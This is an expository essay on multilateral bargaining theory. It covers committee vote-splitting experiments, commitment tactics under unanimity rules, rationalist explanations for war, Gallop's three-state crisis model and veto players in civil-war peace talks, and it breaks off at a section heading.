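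Other predictions did better. About 62% of proposals gave a real share to exactly as many members as the vote required, and 85% of first-round proposals passed. Participants also learned to ask for more as they played. The 2020 paper finds "little support for the theory", while the published version, *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021), describes the same outcomes as qualitatively in line with the stationary equilibrium. The later description seems fair for who gets included and how soon the members agree, but not for how much the proposer takes.

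Proposers also kept less than theory predicts when one member held a veto. In an experiment by Kagel, Sung and Winter in which delay cost little, veto holders who proposed kept 62% of the money, compared with a predicted 92%. Only 54% of proposals passed at once, although the theory again predicts no delay. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, by Miller and Vanberg, reports an experiment in which first proposals failed more often in larger groups and under the unanimity rule. Part of the reason may be that when every vote is necessary, one dissatisfied or confused member is enough to cause delay.

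Experimenters have also varied members' chances of proposing in groups of three, with mixed results. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli found that people chose partners about as often as the stationary equilibrium predicts. Diermeier and Morton, whose games had a deadline, found the best fit with a simpler rule in which the proposer picks any winning coalition and divides the money equally within it.

### Why proposers ask for less

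Members' offers after a rejection are direct evidence against stationarity. In groups of three, members who had not made the failed proposal offered its proposer 17% of the money in the next round, and offered each other 32%. In groups of five, members who had voted against the proposal offered its proposer 11% and the others 17%, while those who had voted for it did not offer the proposer less. These lower offers are much milder than Shaked's punishments, but they depend on history in the same way.

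Baranski and Morton suggest that proposers who expect this retaliation may ask for less, which can explain some of the shortfall. In groups of three, a failed proposer could expect an average of 0.28 of the money in the next round, and each of the others 0.36. If delay cost nothing, a responder who foresaw this would hold out for 0.36 instead of 0.33. Ann could still keep 0.64, well above the 0.52 that participants asked for. But a rejection would now cost her more, so she might offer extra to be safe.

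Fairness doesn't easily explain the experimental results. Maria Montero solved the model for members who dislike unequal outcomes and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the proposer gets even more. Members who hate being left behind fear being excluded in the next round, so they accept less now. This doesn't fit the experiments, in which people mostly rejected offers close to the standard prediction and would presumably have rejected lower ones too.

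Short lookahead doesn't explain the small shares by itself either. A selfish member who considered only the current round would accept almost anything, because rejecting would seem to leave her with nothing. But short lookahead and a dislike of inequality might together explain the small shares. Baranski and Morton consider members who look no further than the current vote and who lose β times their average lead over the others. Such a member prefers an equal split within a bare majority to an equal split among all n members if β is below (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five members.

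An equal split within a bare majority would give the proposer a share of 0.50, 0.33 or 0.25 in groups of three, five or seven, whatever the value of δ. These shares are closer than the stationary predictions to what participants asked for in games without messages, but the stationary predictions are closer in games with messages. The calculation is still incomplete, because at the same values of β the proposer would rather take more than her partners. An equal split also requires partners who are willing to reject anything much less equal.

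Members may also misjudge their chances of being picked to propose. Nunnari and Zapal suggest that those who were not picked this time wrongly believe they are more likely to be picked next time, so they expect more from another round and ask for more now. This error would have to be very large to be the full explanation. Baranski and Morton estimate that an equal split between two partners in a group of three makes sense only if members believe the current proposer has almost no chance of being picked again.

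Messages brought the proposer's share closer to the prediction, apparently because they made members compete. In the chat records, proposers played members off against each other, and some members asked proposers to leave others out. Retaliation was also common in these games, which means that participants still weren't using stationary strategies even though the shares moved toward the stationary equilibrium.

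People seem to look ahead more when they vote than when they propose. Voters were more willing to reject an offer when they lost little by delaying, as the model predicts, but proposers did not offer more to make up for it. First proposals therefore failed more often in those cases, whereas in the stationary equilibrium the first proposal always passes.

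## A unanimous vote in which every member can commit beforehand

Members of Baron and Ferejohn's committee can only vote on what a proposer offers them. Governments negotiating with each other can also commit themselves before they vote. If they all do this at once, they risk the same clash as the two strangers who bargained by letter.

### Two parties who commit at once

Vincent Crawford built the first formal model of this problem in 1982, for two parties. According to Miettinen and Vanberg's summary, if commitments are unlikely enough to hold, the model has only one equilibrium, in which both parties make aggressive, incompatible demands.

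A simplified version shows why. Ann and Bob will split a pie evenly if neither is committed. Beforehand, each can commit to a demand, and each commitment holds with probability ρ. If only one holds, that party gets its demand and the other takes the rest. If both hold and the demands add up to more than 1, both get nothing. Suppose both plan to demand half, but Ann considers demanding everything. If her commitment holds, she gets the whole pie when Bob's fails and nothing when his holds, so her expected share is 1 − ρ instead of 1/2. She gains by switching if ρ is below 1/2, and so does Bob. Both then demand everything, and each has an expected share of less than half.

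In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added a small cost of committing, which rules out moderate demands even when commitments are reliable. Pei restates the argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025). Ann never gains by paying to demand half, because she would get at least as much by staying flexible, whatever Bob does. Once both know this, demanding 0.8 is worse for Ann than demanding everything with probability 0.8 and otherwise staying flexible. That lottery costs less on average, and if Bob is flexible it gives her 0.9 instead of 0.8. So neither party demands anything between half and the whole. If commitments hold 90% of the time and cost very little, both parties demand everything, they clash 81% of the time, and each expects less than 0.1.

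### Three members with a veto each

Miettinen and Vanberg put commitments of this kind into the committee with a random proposer. Each round has four steps:

1. All members simultaneously announce the smallest share they will accept.
2. Each announcement holds with probability ρ, independently of the others. A member whose announcement fails has a loophole and is free to accept less.
3. Everyone sees which announcements held.
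4. A random draw picks a proposer, and the members vote. If the proposal fails, all commitments lapse and a new round begins.

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol need a unanimous vote, that δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, and that each announces a demand of 5/11 of the pie. If no announcement holds, the proposer gives the other two what waiting is worth to them and keeps the rest. If exactly one holds, the member who made it gets 5/11, whoever proposes. If two or three hold, there is no deal. Half of all rounds therefore end in a deal, so each member expects 10/33 of the pie, and waiting for the next round is worth 0.9 times that, or 3/11. This is consistent with the demand of 5/11, which is exactly what remains when the other two each accept 3/11.

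Ann can't gain by demanding more than 5/11, since no deal could then satisfy her even if the other two were free of their commitments. If she demands slightly less, she gets less in deals that would have happened anyway. To make more deals possible, she would have to leave enough for a second member whose commitment held. But giving Bob 5/11 and Carol 3/11 leaves Ann 3/11, which she could get by waiting, so she has no reason to demand less. The same argument works for any ρ and δ, which is why the most aggressive demands are always an equilibrium under unanimity.

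All three would be better off if they all asked for less. Ann can see this, but looking further ahead doesn't help her because she can change only her own demand.

Now suppose each demands 1/3. The demands are compatible, so the members agree at once, and waiting is worth 0.3. This outcome is efficient, but if Carol's announcement fails, she will accept 0.3, which leaves an extra 0.033 for the others to compete for. The proposer can keep it, so Bob might raise his demand to 0.367 in the hope of getting it when someone else proposes.

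His higher demand matters only if it holds. With probability ρ², the other two announcements also hold, there is no deal, and Bob loses 0.033. With probability 1 − ρ², at least one of the others has a loophole. Bob then gains 0.033 if he is not the proposer, which happens two thirds of the time. (If he is the proposer, he would have got the extra anyway.) Raising his demand therefore pays if

(2/3)(1 − ρ²) > ρ²,

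or ρ² < 2/5. An efficient equilibrium exists only if ρ is at least √(2/5), about 0.63. The discount factor drops out because it affects the gain and the loss equally.

Unreliable commitments cause little delay if ρ is close to zero. Hardly any announcement then holds, and almost every round ends in a deal, although no equilibrium is perfectly efficient.

### Larger groups

With n members, the same comparison gives the condition

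ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

In other words, the probability that all the other members' commitments hold must be at least 0.4 in a group of three, and almost 0.5 in a large group. Each commitment must therefore be more reliable in a larger group. If each commitment holds 90% of the time, an efficient equilibrium exists for at most eight members. Miettinen and Vanberg also prove that no efficient equilibrium of any kind exists below the threshold, even with unequal demands.

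The most aggressive equilibrium gets worse as the group grows. A deal requires at least n − 1 loopholes in the same round, which has a probability of

(1 − ρ)^(n − 1) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Members | Lowest ρ for an efficient equilibrium | Chance of a deal per round at ρ = 0.5, most aggressive demands | Chance of a deal per round at ρ = 0.5, mildest equal demands in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 50% | 88% |
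| 5 | 0.82 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1% | 62% |
| 27 | 0.97 | about 1 in 5 million | 12% |

The last column comes from applying the argument about Bob's higher demand to cases in between, where a deal needs some loopholes but fewer than n − 1. At ρ = 0.5, ten members can be in an equilibrium that needs only five loopholes. One who asks for more loses when exactly five of the others have loopholes and gains when more do, and the losses outweigh the gains. (Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, give a stricter condition for such equilibria, but it counts the spare loopholes as if the required ones always came from the same members.)

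The predicted delay depends heavily on which equilibrium the members play. At δ = 0.9, delay among ten members wastes about 6% of the pie with the mildest demands and 90% with the most aggressive. With 27 members, even the mildest demands waste about 41%. The claim that unanimity works badly in large groups therefore doesn't depend on assuming the worst equilibrium, although the largest predicted losses do depend on it.

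### Outvoting a single member

Suppose instead that Ann, Bob and Carol decide by majority, and that all three have committed to demanding 0.4. Ann proposes and needs one partner. Bob and Carol demand the same share, so each has some chance of being left out. If Bob had demanded 0.39, Ann would have picked him every time. Carol could then undercut him by demanding 0.38, and this continues until neither demands more than they expect to get by waiting. The commitments then have no effect, and the members immediately agree on the same division as without them. The proposer gets 0.7, one partner gets 0.3 and the third member gets nothing.

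Miettinen and Vanberg prove that this happens under any rule short of unanimity, whatever the value of ρ. If five members need four votes, the proposer gets the votes of the three members who require the smallest shares and leaves out the one who requires the largest. At δ = 0.9, each partner gets 0.18 and the proposer keeps 0.46. A group of 27 agrees in the first round if it needs 26 votes, but might wait for years if it needs all 27.

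This sudden change depends on members committing separately. Under the all-but-one rule, two members who could bind themselves to vote together would have a veto, and could hold out for more as one member does under unanimity. The proposer could respond by offering one of them more to break the pact, so the rule still makes holding out harder, but it may not remove the problem.

The majority outcome is also no more equal. If members under unanimity rule coordinate on demanding 1/3 each and ρ is high enough, they agree just as quickly as under majority rule, and everyone gets a share.

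### Committing in turn and meeting more often

Letting members commit one after another, rather than simultaneously, does not guarantee efficiency. In the 2023 version of the model, a member's commitment lapses if the draw makes her the proposer, so three members need a ρ of at least 0.5 for an efficient equilibrium if they announce simultaneously, and about 0.47 if they announce in sequence. Carol can hear Bob's announcement before she makes her own, but she doesn't know whether it will hold, so she can still gamble that it won't.

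Meeting more often has a larger effect. Suppose loopholes arrive at random, on average once a year for each member. A commitment then survives until the next meeting with probability 0.37 if meetings are yearly, and 0.92 if they are monthly. Under Miettinen and Vanberg's threshold, an efficient equilibrium exists only if three members meet at least every five and a half months, ten members every 30 days, and 27 members every ten days. With meetings this frequent, a member should expect to lose by asking for more, because a loophole is unlikely to appear before the vote.

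But the aggressive equilibrium still exists, and frequent meetings lengthen its delay. Agreement in it requires all but one of the members to have loopholes in the same round, which happens less often when rounds are short. The average wait for three members rises from 1.4 years with yearly meetings to 4.6 years with monthly ones. When meetings are very frequent, delay is no longer inevitable, but the members have to coordinate to avoid it, as in Nash's demand game. Another equilibrium causes less delay because it requires only one loophole. With 27 members, the first loophole would appear after about two weeks on average.

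These calculations also assume that members commit afresh before every meeting. But a government that has made a promise in an election campaign cannot drop it after each failed vote. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies two parties whose commitments last until they decay at random. The parties start with incompatible demands and agree when one party's commitment decays. Here, extra meetings before the first decay would achieve nothing.

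### If nobody can see which commitments held

Miettinen and Vanberg assume that, before anyone makes a proposal, everyone knows which members are still bound by their commitments. Members are therefore unsure whether a commitment will hold when they make it, but not when they vote. In real talks, the other governments usually know what a leader has promised, but not whether the promise will hold.

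The model does not cover this case, but we can rework the example in which three members each announce 1/3 and waiting is worth 0.3. Ann proposes without knowing whether Bob or Carol is bound. She can give both their full 1/3 and keep 1/3 for certain, or she can offer Bob only 0.3, which leaves her 0.367 if he is free and 0.3 if he is bound and the proposal fails. The lower offer is better for her only if ρ, the probability that he is bound, is below 1/2. Otherwise she gives both the full amount, and the others gain nothing from the chance that Bob is free. If Bob asks for more than 1/3, his demand is the largest, so proposers will often offer him only 0.3 to test it, and on balance he loses.

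An efficient equilibrium therefore exists for any number of members whenever ρ is at least 1/2. With 27 members, the threshold falls from 0.97 to 0.5 if nobody can see the loopholes. So the unavoidable delay comes partly from uncertainty about which commitments will hold and partly from everyone learning the answer before the vote. The calculation covers only one equilibrium, and others with delay may exist. If ρ is below 1/2, proposers prefer to gamble when everyone demands an equal share, so some proposals fail even though a deal was possible.

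If the members can't see the announcements either, a commitment doesn't affect what a proposer offers. It can only make Bob refuse an offer he would otherwise have accepted. If committing itself lowers a member's payoff at all, nobody does it, and the members agree immediately.

### Precedents

Members of standing organisations bargain repeatedly, and a concession today can become the starting point next time. Pei studies this for two parties who divide a new pie in every period. Each can stay flexible or, at a small cost, commit to any share of at least half. Commitments always hold, and incompatible ones destroy that period's pie. If both parties are flexible, they repeat the last division they reached. The first half of a pie is worth more to a party than the second, so equal shares maximise their combined payoff.

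If past deals did not affect the status quo, the argument from 2008 would apply in every period, and nobody would commit to less than everything. But when past deals set the status quo, there are equilibria in which patient parties commit to half almost all the time. One might expect the opposite, since winning everything once gives a party a large advantage in later periods.

This happens because a flexible party has much more to lose. If Bob were certain that Ann would demand half, he would stay flexible to save the cost of committing. But then Ann could demand everything and establish a precedent that leaves him with almost nothing from then on. So both usually commit to half. Suppose δ = 0.99, half a pie is worth 0.71 of a whole one, and a commitment costs 1% of the value of a whole pie. By Pei's equations, each party commits to half in about 97.6% of periods, stays flexible in 2.4%,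 and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. The parties can sustain this pattern without threatening punishments that would hurt them both.

The parties benefit from restraint here because each cares about deals far beyond the current one. In Miettinen and Vanberg's committee, bargaining ends with the first agreement, so members have no precedents to protect. Pei proves only that restrained equilibria exist, and only for two parties. A lopsided precedent can also persist, because the party that has everything usually keeps it.

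### What people do with commitments

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested commitments by having pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a division, and if the other refused it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit to a minimum beforehand. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, but responders asked for about half. When both could commit simultaneously, they settled even closer to half. Proposers committed too, though in theory they had no reason to.

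In the later rounds, almost every pair in both versions reached a deal. Without commitments, a substantial number of proposals still failed. People may have used commitments to agree on an even split rather than to fight over a larger share. But the commitments in this experiment could not fail, so nobody could gamble on one failing. Two people may also find an even split more easily than 27 governments would.

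### Vetoes in international organisations

Miettinen and Vanberg apply their model to organisations that need every member's consent for important decisions. The European Union has made little progress on sensitive questions since it enlarged in 2004, and the World Trade Organization's Doha round stalled after that organisation had also grown. These bodies also meet rarely. EU leaders normally hold full summits about four times a year, and the main climate conference takes place once a year. The model predicts the longest delays for groups like these, which are large and meet infrequently.

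Some evidence also suggests that members use this tactic in practice. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, Turkey's president took a hard public position, which observers read as an attempt to win concessions. Viktor Orbán used similar tactics in the EU and NATO as Hungary's prime minister. In *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays*, a release from his university, Hanken, Miettinen describes pressure on the EU over unrelated disputes about funding and the rule of law. A member that vetoes one decision to gain on another may well be seeking a larger share rather than objecting to the decision itself.

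But enlargement adds different interests as well as vetoes, so there may no longer be any deal that everyone prefers to none. The model rules this out by assuming a fixed pie that all members want to divide. It fits climate talks least well, because a country can refuse to cut its emissions and still benefit when others cut theirs, and removing its veto would not make it take part.

Delay under unanimity can also arise without any commitments. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) study a proposer and two responders who privately know what they would get if talks failed. Under unanimity, a responder who votes against the first offer can convince the proposer that this fallback is good and so get a better offer in the second round. They find no such reason to refuse under majority rule, because the proposer can turn to the other responder if one seems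 to require a better offer. This model and the commitment model both predict more delay under unanimity, so one cannot tell from a long record of vetoes which is at work.

Miettinen and Vanberg list other possible causes of delay. Members may wait because the pie is likely to grow, or because they are too optimistic about their future bargaining power. In Wolitzky's model, talks can fail because responders see offers only imperfectly. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know when governments made their public promises and what ended each blockage. If commitments caused the delay, deals should follow events that gave governments an excuse to retreat, such as new evidence that undermined the reason for their position. General comparisons of large and small organisations can't show whether deals followed such events.

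The case for dropping unanimity also depends on what happens to members who lose a vote. In the model, an outvoted member gets nothing, which is no worse than having no deal. But a real majority can impose a tax or a foreign policy that leaves an outvoted country worse off than before. Nicole Koenig's survey of diplomatic sources in 2020 found only six EU states in favour of more majority voting. Members would be at less risk of being made worse off under an all-but-one rule than under the EU's existing qualified majority, which for most proposals needs 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. But the one country left out could still lose a lot, and it might be the same country every time.

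In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe propose majority rule with a right of veto, to protect minorities while making better use of what each member knows about a reform. Their proposal addresses a different problem from dividing a pie. If every member could still veto any division, each would have a reason to commit in advance to doing so.

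## A crisis among three states

A member of the unanimous committee can block a deal but cannot force a result on the others, whereas states in a dispute can go to war. Since war destroys part of what they are fighting over, they should gain by agreeing beforehand on something close to the war's likely outcome. Under mild assumptions, such an agreement always exists between two states, but it may not exist among three.

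### Why two states should find a deal

War hurts every side, yet states keep fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two states that have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that.

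More generally, let p be the probability that the first state wins, and let a and b be the two states' costs of war as fractions of what is at stake. War is worth p − a to the first state and 1 − p − b to the second. Both prefer peace if the first state's share lies between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range has width a + b, so it exists whenever war is costly to either state. A stronger state can demand more because its strength shifts the range, but the width stays the same.

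The argument assumes that a true probability of victory exists, that neither state likes to gamble, and that the states can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon thinks all three assumptions are reasonable. Even a dispute that seems to allow only two outcomes can have intermediate ones if the parties pay each other, link it to other issues or draw lots. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

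Fearon concludes that rational leaders go to war for one of two reasons. The first is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each state is sure that it would win the $100, war seems worth $80 to each, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but a weak state gains by pretending to be strong. The second reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one side would later want to break it.

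Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that researchers have relied too much on private information to explain war. British leaders in the 1930s were unsure what Hitler wanted, but the more they learned, the surer they became that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. Private information also explains long wars poorly, including many civil wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other well.

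Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 this year and another next year. A war in either year reduces each state's payoff by 0.1 and gives the winner everything from then on. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.1 next year. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. If it waits, the rising state will fight next year rather than give it more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, even if it gets all of this year's pie, so it attacks. The rising state would promise it 0.4 of next year's pie to prevent this, but would have no reason to keep the promise. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, it could expect at least 0.4 next year without any promise, and the two could agree.

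Powell treats indivisible issues as commitment problems too. Two claimants to a throne would both do better by drawing lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, than by fighting. But neither can commit to accepting the result, because the loser could still go to war.

### Making a threat believable

A state that is willing to fight may find it hard to prove this, since an unwilling state would make the same threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposes that leaders who back down in a public confrontation suffer politically at home, and suffer more the longer the confrontation continues. Political scientists call this harm audience costs. They work like the promises that Schelling's union officials made to their members. A leader who keeps escalating makes backing down more damaging, and the other side can learn from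 this whether the leader would fight.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) describe two continuing debates, about whether audience costs exist and how to detect them. These debates are hard to settle partly because leaders who expect to be punished for backing down will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so punishment may be rare even if leaders do fear it.

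### Three states and one policy

In *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2017), a third state can make war unavoidable even without Fearon's two causes, private information and commitment problems. All three states know one another's strength, preferences and costs of war, and any agreement they all accept holds.

The states disagree about a policy that will affect all of them, such as the limits on a country's nuclear programme. The possible policies lie on a line, and each state loses an amount equal to the distance between the final policy and its own ideal. It also pays a cost if it fights. The game has four steps:

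1. A mediator who wants only peace proposes a policy. If there are policies that would keep the peace, the mediator picks the middle one. Otherwise, the proposal is the ideal policy of the state in the middle.
2. All three states simultaneously choose whether to accept the proposal or attack one of the others. If all accept, the proposal becomes policy.
3. If only two states are at war, the third decides whether to join.
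4. The winner sets the policy at its own ideal. Each state's chance of winning is its share of the total strength of the states that are fighting.

Gallop leaves the proposal to a mediator so that a proposer's greed cannot be the cause of war. We can see what else might cause it by putting numbers into his equations:

| | Ideal policy | Strength | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
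| State 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| State 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.55 |

State 1 is as strong as state 2. If they fight, the policy is equally likely to end up at 0 or 0.2, so state 1 expects to lose 0.1 from the policy and 0.05 from the war. It will therefore attack state 2 if the proposal is above 0.15. State 3 would beat state 1 three times in four, so by attacking it expects to lose 0.25 from the policy and 0.55 from the war, or 0.80 in total. That is as bad for state 3 as a policy of 0.20, so it will attack if the proposal is below 0.20. No policy is both at most 0.15 and at least 0.20, so no proposal can guarantee peace.

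Fear of the third state would not stop either attack. If states 1 and 2 fight, state 3 expects to lose 0.90 by staying out. Joining would reduce its expected loss from the policy to 0.36, but the cost of war would bring its total loss to 0.91, so it stays out. If states 1 and 3 fight, state 2 would lose 0.65 by staying out and 1.02 by joining, so it stays out too. The mediator proposes 0.2, state 1 attacks state 2, and state 3 stays out.

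Any two of these states could have settled if the third had not existed. States 1 and 3, for example, could have agreed on anything between 0.20 and 0.80. Two states always have a bargaining range because both compare the proposal with the same war. In this three-state crisis, state 1 compares it with a war against state 2, while state 3 compares it with a war against state 1.

### The joiner's choice

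If state 3's cost of war falls from 0.55 to 0.10, it will join a war between states 1 and 2, because it expects to lose 0.46 by joining and 0.90 by staying out. State 1 must now expect an attack on state 2 to start a three-way war, which state 3 wins 60% of the time. State 1's expected loss from attacking therefore rises to 0.69, up from 0.15, and it accepts any policy up to 0.69. State 3's lower cost of war also leads it to reject any policy below 0.65. All three states accept policies from 0.65 to 0.69. State 2 accepts them because any attack it made would also start a three-way war, in which it would lose 1.02.

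State 1 sees this only if it looks one move beyond its own attack. If it considered only its chances against state 2, it would still expect to lose 0.15. It would reject a proposal of 0.67, attack, and end up in a war with an expected loss of 0.69.

State 3 has to look just as far ahead. If it attacks state 2, state 1 will join the war, because state 1 would lose 0.80 by staying out and 0.69 by joining. This raises state 3's expected loss from 0.30 to 0.46. If state 3 overlooked this, it would reject any policy below 0.70. State 1 would accept no policy above 0.69, so the peace would fail over a difference of 0.01. Neither state needs to look further ahead, because the game ends once the joiner has chosen.

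State 3's cost of war affects the outcome in both directions:

| State 3's cost of war | Would it join a war between 1 and 2? | Policies that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Yes | None |
| 0.10 | Yes | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| 0.55 | No | None |
| 0.70 | No | 0.05 to 0.15 |

When state 3's cost of war is 0.03, it is so ready to fight that state 1 cannot offer it enough. At 0.30, it is reluctant to attack but would still join a war, which is the best combination for peace. At 0.55, it no longer deters state 1 but would still attack if the policy were too far from its ideal. At 0.70, it will accept almost any policy. Gallop points out that a higher cost of war can make a state more willing to compromise but can also stop it from deterring others.

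Because the states choose simultaneously, they can also end up in a war that all would like to avoid. Suppose state 3's cost is 0.10 and the proposal is 0.67. If state 1 expects state 3 to attack it, it would rather attack state 2 and bring it into the war than face state 3 alone. If state 3 expects state 1 to do this, state 3 will be fighting anyway, so it loses nothing by attacking at once. This is an equilibrium, but state 3 never gains by attacking rather than accepting and joining later if necessary. Theorists can therefore set this equilibrium aside, as they do with committee votes that pass a bad proposal only because no single vote matters.

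### How often three-party disputes end in war

Gallop shows that the model can produce four outcomes: peace because some policy satisfies everyone, peace because the risk that a third state might join deters an attack, a war between two states, and a war among all three. He sees the second outcome in the Taiwan Strait, where China expects the United States to respond to an invasion. His example of failed deterrence is Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, which Syria could neither prevent nor ignore.

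Gallop calculated the model's outcome for 6,888,000 combinations of ideal policies, strengths and costs, and found war in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%. This percentage depends on which values he included, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes lead to war. Comparisons between combinations are more informative. War was generally more common when ideal policies were further apart, and less common when some states were much stronger than others.

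Real disputes with more parties do become wars more often. Gallop uses records of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. About 15% of disputes with more than two states became wars, compared with 2% of disputes with two. About 10% of disputes with exactly three states became wars.

But these are raw proportions, and Gallop uses them only to motivate his model. A dispute over something important may both attract more states and be more likely to lead to war. War can also attract states, as it does in his model, and he does not say whether the count includes states that joined after the fighting began. Testing the model would require knowing which states were involved before the first attack and how far apart their aims were.

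His doctoral thesis, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory* (Gallop, 2015), provides somewhat better evidence. He compared a standard model, which treats each pair of states separately, with one that allows for connections across a network of states. The network model was substantially better at predicting conflicts he had not used to fit it. This suggests that third parties matter, but they could matter for many reasons other than a missing bargaining range.

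### Whether this is a new cause of war

Gallop presents his result as an explanation for war that needs neither private information nor a commitment problem. The example gives some reason to doubt that no commitment problem is involved. With state 3's cost at 0.55, all three states would prefer a policy of 0.14 to the war between states 1 and 2. State 3 would lose 0.86 instead of 0.90. But it cannot be trusted to accept 0.14, because if the others accept, it can reduce its loss to 0.80 by attacking state 1. If it could bind itself in advance not to attack, all three states would be better off.

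One could therefore call this a commitment problem, as Powell does with indivisible issues. Gallop would reply that no state wants to break an agreement it has made, and that the danger comes from a third state that might spoil an agreement between the other two. This disagreement is partly about words, but if state 3 could make a binding promise, peace would be possible even if the states' preferences and strengths stayed the same.

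Payments could also prevent the war. Suppose the policy is 0.2 and state 2 pays 0.06 to state 1 and 0.01 to state 3. State 1 then loses 0.14 instead of the 0.15 it expects from attacking, and state 3 loses 0.79 instead of 0.80. State 2 loses 0.07, compared with the 0.60 it would lose if state 1 attacked. Gallop's model allows no such payments, but Fearon argued that states can usually pay each other or link issues. How much the result matters therefore depends on how often states in a dispute can offer something the others value.

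The result also depends on what the states are disputing. When three states in Gallop's model divide a good instead of setting a common policy, some division always prevents war. A policy is a single number that applies to all three, whereas a division gives each state its own share. His thesis extends the model to any number of states. The danger of war remains and often increases in disputes over policy, while disputes over territory are much more peaceful. But Gallop notes that the economist Debraj Ray found the opposite, with more conflict over goods that the winners can keep. The contrast may therefore depend on how each model represents conflict.

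In the basic model, states in a three-way war all fight each other, although two states with similar aims each benefit if the other wins. Gallop also considers alliances, in which two states that fight together have a better chance of winning than their separate strengths imply. In the example, state 3 was only just unwilling to defend state 2. If fighting together raised each ally's chance of victory by one percentage point, state 3 would join, and any policy from 0.20 to 0.70 would keep the peace. In general, a small advantage like this leaves all four outcomes possible. A larger one makes wars rarer but bigger, and a very large one makes the game equivalent to bargaining between two parties.

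Gallop's states can also deliver whatever they agree to, but real governments may be less able to. *Weak sovereignty and interstate war* (Wolford and Rider, 2024) studies a government that may be unwilling or unable to make its own subjects comply with a deal. The other side then has to judge whether people who took no part in the negotiations will keep to it.

### Signals with more than one audience

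A public promise might make state 3's threat to join believable. With a cost of war of 0.55, state 3 would lose 0.91 by defending state 2 and 0.90 by staying out. If its leader publicly promised to defend state 2 and would lose 0.02 at home by breaking that promise, state 3 would do better by joining. State 1 would then accept any policy up to 0.69, and there would be a wide range of peaceful settlements.

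State 1 only has to believe the promise, so it would be just as cautious if it mistakenly thought that state 3's cost was 0.10. Gallop notes that when full information would lead to war, uncertainty may be the only hope for peace. This reverses the usual lesson about private information, but state 3 also has a reason to exaggerate, and state 1 should expect that.

*Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager, 2015) argues that a dispute among more than two states gives them ways to communicate that two states alone do not have. In Trager's account, a third state's statements can convey its intentions even if it gives up nothing by making them.

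An extra audience can also make communication harder. *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (Wolford 2014) studies a state that wants to convince an enemy that it will fight while keeping a partner that will leave if the war looks too costly. *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, also by Wolford, gives the example of a government that prepares a bombing campaign instead of an invasion. This reassures the partner, but the enemy may take it as a sign of weakness, refuse to concede and end up in a war that would not have happened if the government had acted alone. When the enemy is strong, the partner instead reduces the risk of war by discouraging the government from bluffing.

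The third party may instead be a state whose diplomatic opposition would make the war more costly. In *War and diplomacy on the world stage*, Wolford (2020) finds that if opposition would raise the cost modestly, the threat of it discourages risky bluffs. If opposition would raise the cost a great deal, a state that is willing to fight may hide its willingness, even though it could credibly warn the enemy. This keeps its diplomatic support but raises the risk of war. War is also more likely when third parties believe that the state is generally restrained.

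Such a government cannot easily solve the problem by telling each audience something different. If it threatens the enemy in private, the public will not punish it for backing down, so the enemy has less reason to believe the threat. But its supporters will also hear any threat it makes in public.

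## Peace talks with several armed groups

In Gallop's crisis, a third state could ruin an agreement between two others by attacking one of them. An armed group in a civil war can do the same by refusing to stop fighting. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) argues that civil wars last longer when they have more veto players, meaning parties that must approve a settlement.

*Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012), a chapter of his later book, sets three conditions for a veto player: it has its own aims, holds together as an organisation, and could keep the war going alone. Two factions with identical aims therefore count as one, and a militia that would collapse without its patron doesn't count. EU governments know whose consent a treaty needs, but no rule grants vetoes in a civil war. A mediator has to guess which groups could fight on, and each group has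 a reason to exaggerate its strength.

### Why more groups make a deal harder

Each additional veto player can rule out settlements that the others would accept. Suppose the parties are negotiating a region's level of self-rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The government will accept up to 0.6, and one rebel group insists on at least 0.3, so any level from 0.3 to 0.6 is acceptable to both. If a second group insists on at least 0.5, only levels from 0.5 to 0.6 remain, and if a third insists on at least 0.7, no level is acceptable to everyone. As in Gallop's model, the problem arises because a single policy has to suit every party.

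Private information also matters more when there are more groups. If each group has an independent 80% chance of accepting the mediator's text, the chance that four groups all accept is only 41%. Fighting can correct mistaken beliefs about who is strong, but Cunningham argues that it does so less clearly when there are many parties. A government that defeats one group may learn little about how it would do against another.

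The groups could reduce these problems by negotiating as a bloc. But groups that agree about land may disagree about religion or the army, so alliances shift from one issue to the next.

### The value of signing last

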